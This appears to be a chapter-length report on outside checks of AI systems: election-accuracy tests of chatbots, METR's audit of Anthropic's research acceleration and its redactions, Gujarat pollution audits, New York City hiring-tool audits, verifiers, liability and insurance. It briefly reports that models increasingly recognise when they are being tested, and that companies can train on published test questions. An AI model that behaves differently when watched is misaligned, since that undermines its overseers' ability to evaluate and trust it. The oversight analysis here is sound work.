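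Testers who are independent of AI companies can still have other interests. The public broadcasters compete with AI assistants for readers and want more control over how the assistants use their work. Hiding the assistants' names kept the journalists from favouring one, but they could still have been too hard on all four. Innovating for the Public Good also asked questions reflecting attacks on Democratic candidates, and its announcement mentions no equivalent for Republicans. This matters little when checking a registration deadline, but it could affect judgments about what counts as misleading.

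Publishing the questions lets a company train its model on them or fix those answers alone. A tester can guard against this by keeping some questions secret. If a chatbot got 95% of the published questions right but only 80% of similar secret ones, the lower figure would be a better guide for users. The tester could publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the secret questions beforehand and release the questions later to prove that nobody had changed them. But the company receives each question as soon as the tester asks it, so the tester needs new ones for every round. New questions are easier to write for elections because dates, candidates and rules keep changing.

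Repeating a test frequently is expensive if people score every answer, but software can at least collect the answers. Abazorius (2026), in *Q&A*, describes a dashboard built at MIT to track chatbots' answers about the midterms in real time. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the researchers still thought it was too early for firm conclusions about accuracy.

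### Whether anyone acts on the ratings

A good rating of chatbots could help users a great deal. If the October figures are right, a voter who switched from Claude to ChatGPT would get about 10 wrong answers in 100 on voting logistics instead of 33. The switch would avoid about 70% of the errors without the voter checking any answers. By comparison, the junior clinicians described earlier caught only 15.8% of the errors they were looking for.

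There is little evidence that people use ratings this way, and none of these testers reported whether voters saw the results or switched chatbots because of them. Other surveys suggest that many people already trust AI to be accurate. Just over a third of UK adults told the BBC they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. Anchor Change, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's experts, reports a poll of voters who had used or might use AI for political information. Of these, 43% named fact-checking as a use.

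Ratings also tend to arrive late. Innovating for the Public Good announced its October results eight days before Election Day, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue published its June measurements in September.

Companies may be more likely to act on test results than users are. In 2024 the German organisation AlgorithmWatch tested four AI models on elections in three German states. It sent the companies its findings on the two states that voted on 1 September, then used the third state's election on 22 September to see whether the answers had changed. Only Microsoft's answers had changed.

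## Outside audits of AI companies

Anyone can ask a chatbot about registration deadlines and count the wrong answers, but the public can't see how many tests an AI company ran before it published a good score, what its unreleased models can do, or whether its logs are complete. In an audit, an outside party with access the public lacks examines an organisation's systems and claims. A user who can't judge an AI system's answer might still be able to rely on an auditor who has examined the company.

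### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models. On 5 November 2026 it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment is a good test of auditing because METR saw far more than outsiders normally do and could publish only part of what it saw. However, its findings can't be used to check whether a particular answer from Claude is right.

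A METR team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the internal data it saw, which includes measurements from each stage of training, the computing power used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. METR relied on records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

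METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR considered its overall estimate less precise than that interval and would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

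Inside access raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 by adding the recent internal models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had hardly sped up, apart from one jump.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted evidence.

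| METR's conclusion | What readers can examine |
|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast as before | The benchmark index and its confidence interval |
| AI causes most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80% | Very little, since Anthropic redacted the main reasons |
| No clear bottleneck is about to slow progress | Very little, since Anthropic redacted the analysis |

### A figure just below two

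METR also compared what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

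The public report's description of the acceleration as "less than two" was accurate, but the figure was only just below two, and a reader would have assumed a wider margin. METR judged that the report understated the acceleration and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

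Under the policy, a doubling means making as much progress in one year as Anthropic would otherwise make in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the company can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting such a doubling. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment came out, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

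The audit may have had little to do with the announcement, since Anthropic had warned in an earlier filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Outsiders can't check the decision. As Zinner points out, the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the expected speed-up or its date. METR saw forecasts of this kind but could not publish them.

### What readers learn when the evidence is hidden

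Readers of METR's assessment are in much the same position as Hardwig's layperson. They have little of the evidence for the main claim and need reasons to think METR has it. They also need to know whether METR would have reached a different conclusion if the facts had been different.

There are signs that it would. METR openly disagreed with Anthropic about the August report. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey it cited was small and asked questions that were too coarse. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so the result probably didn't just reflect what they already believed.

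All of this is better evidence of METR's honesty than of its estimate's accuracy. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Even in the public part, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analytical choices, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. A reader who trusts METR completely should still be unsure whether the true figure is above two.

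Redaction can also make the published evidence misleading. Suppose six of an auditor's ten internal measures show a doubling, but the company allows only the four that show almost no change into the report. METR's terms give some protection, because METR could state a conclusion based on all ten and say that important evidence was missing. But an outside critic, who would see only the four, could not tell whether METR had weighed the ten sensibly.

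An audit without redactions isn't necessarily better. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication but redacted nothing. One likely reason is that METR had seen much less worth hiding.

A second team could read the same private records and publish its own estimate. If both teams separately reached about 1.9, readers would have more reason to believe it, provided the teams didn't share the same assumptions. Anthropic could also publish a hash of the redacted material now and the material itself in two years, as with a tester's secret questions. Its stated reason for secrecy applies to information that would help its competitors, and research methods become outdated quickly. Mowshowitz supports having Congress subpoena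 the full report, which would be faster.

### How much an auditor can see

Auditors need different kinds of access to answer different questions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes between asking a model questions, inspecting its internal workings, and examining the records and people around it. Suppose a company claims that its medical chatbot gives a wrong dose in fewer than 1% of answers. An outsider can ask the chatbot 300 questions about doses, but an auditor with the company's logs can see what patients really ask, which may be vaguer and harder to answer.

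An auditor who can read internal records can also find tests the company never published. A chatbot with a 2% error rate has about a 13% chance of answering 100 random questions without a mistake. If the company ran five such tests and published only the best result, the chance that it published a perfect score would be about 51%.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, sets out four AI Assurance Levels based on how much confidence an audit can support. Level 1 is an audit of a particular system over a limited time, much like the outside testing that companies already arrange. At higher levels, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's own statements. Level 4 requires continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor, and this level of assurance might be strong enough to support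 an international treaty.

By that standard, METR's access at Anthropic was deep but well short of Level 4. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR had little means of finding records the company didn't show it. Such access is enough if the company is honest and the auditor's job is to catch mistakes in its reasoning, but it would not be enough for a government that suspected a company of hiding a dangerous model.

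Tests of the model's behaviour can't fully make up for missing records, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its own safety case.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to know roughly as much about its systems as it does and to tell the public what they conclude.

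Deeper access also makes the auditor a more attractive target for thieves. METR's *Updates* page records two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public computer systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An auditor that held details of several companies' training methods would need security as good as the companies' own, which would be hard for a small nonprofit to achieve.

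### Who chose the auditor

METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. Its independence is still limited, because studying an AI company from the inside requires the company's permission. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed this but could not insist on the check.

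METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of its team, who turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Such offers are hard to avoid in a small field where AI companies and their auditors recruit from the same pool of people.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not. The essay points out that some METR staff have close friends at AI companies and that METR shares an office building with employees of AI labs. A financial auditor with similar ties might have to withdraw. Gyges also objects to Anthropic's comparison with bank supervisors, who have legal powers that a bank can't revoke.

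Gyges is right about the powers. The essay came out in September, before METR's assessment, and the criticism METR later published makes it harder to argue that such audits are only for show. But readers can't tell what METR might have written if Anthropic had no control over its access. Measuring how much an auditor's dependence matters would require changing who appoints and pays auditors, then comparing their reports with the truth, as economists have done with factory audits.

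### Factory audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with a high potential for pollution to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. They took 473 factories and randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for two years, leaving the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

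1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, which covered the cost of the measurements and left a modest profit.
3. Engineers from an independent agency went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

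Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

A pass from one of these auditors was almost no evidence that a factory was within the limit. Of every 100 factories, 93 passed but only 41 were within the limit. Even if all seven reported violations were real, a factory that passed had only a 44% chance of being within the limit, compared with 41% for a factory picked at random. A pass therefore multiplied the odds that a factory was within the limit by about 1.13, the same as approval from the reviewer who caught only 16% of an AI's errors. Unlike that reviewer, who missed errors by accident, Gujarat's auditors had a reason to overlook violations.

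Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution standard. If the reduction was the same for particulates, about 10 of every 100 factories would have passed wrongly instead of 52, and a factory that passed would have had about an 80% chance of being within the limit.

Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the factories in the new system. This is strong evidence that the old system's false reports came mainly from its incentives, not from a lack of skill.

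The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The biggest reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it had accurate reports. Gujarat revised its audit rules in 2015 based on the results.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A government that adopted only the central fund might get much less improvement, because an auditor who expected no repeat measurements could still save money by inventing the readings.

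### What would carry over to AI

Paying auditors centrally would be fairly easy to copy. AI companies could pay a levy into a fund that a public body would use to hire auditors. METR already avoids payment from the companies, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But donors can lose interest, and a levy would give auditors steadier funding that didn't depend on pleasing anyone.

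Random assignment is harder because it needs a large pool of qualified auditors. Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke, but very few organisations can judge how fast an AI company's research is improving. Their staff often know one another and the people they audit. Assigning one of three auditors at random would stop a company from choosing the most lenient one, but it wouldn't help much if all three had friends at the company.

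Auditors can check some claims by repeating the measurement. If a company preserves the exact model it tested, a second team can rerun a benchmark and compare the scores. But nobody can directly measure whether AI caused 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic. A second team would have to reinterpret the same records, and METR's own range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how far two honest analysts could differ. Paying auditors to agree in such cases might just teach them to guess what the other team will say.

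Gujarat's regulator could act on accurate reports by punishing factories, or even closing them. By contrast, Anthropic wrote the threshold that METR assessed and decides for itself what to do after meeting it. Zinner says the company's plans include recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for signs of concerning behaviour. Anthropic's policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but the company states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An audit can embarrass a company that ignores its own policy, but nobody outside the company can enforce that policy.

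### New York City's bias audits

Since 2023, a New York City law has required some employers to audit the AI tools they use in hiring. Before using a tool that scores or ranks applicants, an employer must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The central measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

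$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate for the group}}{\text{selection rate for the most selected group}}$$

If a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. US employment agencies have long used 0.8 as a rough warning level. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

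Few employers seem to publish audit reports or the notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides human judgment. An employer can skip the audit if it decides that its recruiters make the real decisions, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they do. If recruiters follow the tool as uncritically as many users follow chatbots, their review does little to protect applicants but still exempts the tool from an outside audit.

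The city's enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller reviewed it in December 2025 and reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants rejected by a tool may never learn that one was used. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about the tools to the city's helpline, 75% of them went to the wrong place.

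The comptroller also repeated some of the department's work, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of those might be lawful, but a gap that large suggests the department's review was not a serious check.

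Employers or tool vendors choose and pay the auditors, as Gujarat's factories did. The city's rules bar auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the company, but an auditor still benefits from being hired again the next year. Fines start at $500 and reach $1,500 for later violations, so a company that expects little enforcement may find it cheaper to skip the audit.

### Licensed verifiers and legal protection

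Some US reformers want states to license private organisations, usually called independent verification organisations, to check AI companies. The idea draws on Hadfield and Clark's work on "regulatory markets", in which a government sets goals and licenses private regulators to meet them, and companies choose and pay their regulator. Supporters argue that private experts can update technical standards faster than a legislature can, and that competition between the organisations would encourage better methods.

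California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, is the best-known attempt. It would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems, but it did not become law that year. An early version offered certified developers a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. California did pass SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, but only after lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits. Anthropic reports that it has signed a White House accord in which companies pledge to work with external auditors or evaluators, though no licensed verifier checks that they keep the pledge.

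Legal protection gives companies a reason to volunteer for an audit. Without it, an honest audit can leave a company worse off in court. If a verifier finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines, a patient's lawyer can use the report to show that the company knew, while a competitor that never checked can say it didn't know. A developer that meets a demanding standard can also fairly expect to know in advance what the law requires of it.

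The strongest objection is that companies would choose the most lenient verifier. A verifier that refused certificates would lose customers to one that granted them easily, so competition could lower standards. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage investments, and many of their top ratings proved badly wrong. Users would learn almost nothing from a certificate as weak as an audit pass in Gujarat, and legal protection would also leave injured people without compensation.

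The amount of protection matters too. A complete defence would end a patient's case as soon as the company produced its certificate. Under a weaker rule, the court would presume the company had taken reasonable care, but the patient could present evidence that it hadn't. The law could also withdraw protection from a company that hid evidence from its verifier, and make verifiers pay for careless audits, as accountants sometimes must. A state could go further and copy Gujarat by assigning each company a verifier and paying for repeat checks. Few companies would volunteer for that without strong legal protection in return.

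### Liability and insurance

Liability can make a company check its AI system even without an outside audit. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction afterwards, which contradicted the airline's policy on another page of the site. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the passenger had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

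The ruling made Air Canada responsible for checking its chatbot's answers, which it could do more easily than its passengers. Air Canada could compare the answers with its fare rules once for all customers. Otherwise, each passenger would have to find the rules and notice the contradiction.

Whether a company finds a check worth paying for depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for:

$$\text{reduction in chance of harm} \times \text{size of harm} \times \text{share the company pays} > \text{cost of the check}$$

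Catalini and colleagues argued that people check AI work only when checking costs less than someone is willing to pay, and liability raises what a company is willing to pay. Suppose a $1 million audit would lower the chance of a $500 million harm by one percentage point, saving society $5 million on average. A company that expects to pay for all the harm would buy the audit, but one that expects to pay for only a tenth would not, because it would save just $500,000.

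In practice, companies may pay only a small share. Someone who took a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice may not realise that the advice caused the illness, or may have no record of the conversation. A small company can go bankrupt before it pays for a large harm. The passenger in the Air Canada case won only a few hundred dollars, and most people would not go to a tribunal for that.

Insurance can help when a company goes bankrupt, because the insurer pays what the company can't. The insurer also has a reason to examine the AI system and charge more for a risky one. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses caused by faulty AI tools. Armilla tests a system first, and the policy can pay out if the system's performance later falls well below the starting level, for example from 95% of answers right to 85%. Most users can't notice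 such a drop, so they would be relying on an insurer that loses money when it happens.

An insurer loses money when it wrongly approves an AI company, unlike an auditor who wants to be hired again. But it can still compete for customers by asking fewer questions, and it has no financial reason to check for harms that don't lead to claims. If a chatbot gives slightly worse advice to millions of people, its insurer may never have to pay a claim.

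Insurers have also been reluctant to cover AI. In late 2025 several large US insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some of their policies. One reason is that many customers may depend on the same model. If 10,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance of a claim each year, their insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will very rarely see more than 130. If they all use one model that has a 1% chance each year of failing for everyone, the insurer will see no claims in most years and 10,000 in a year when the model fails.
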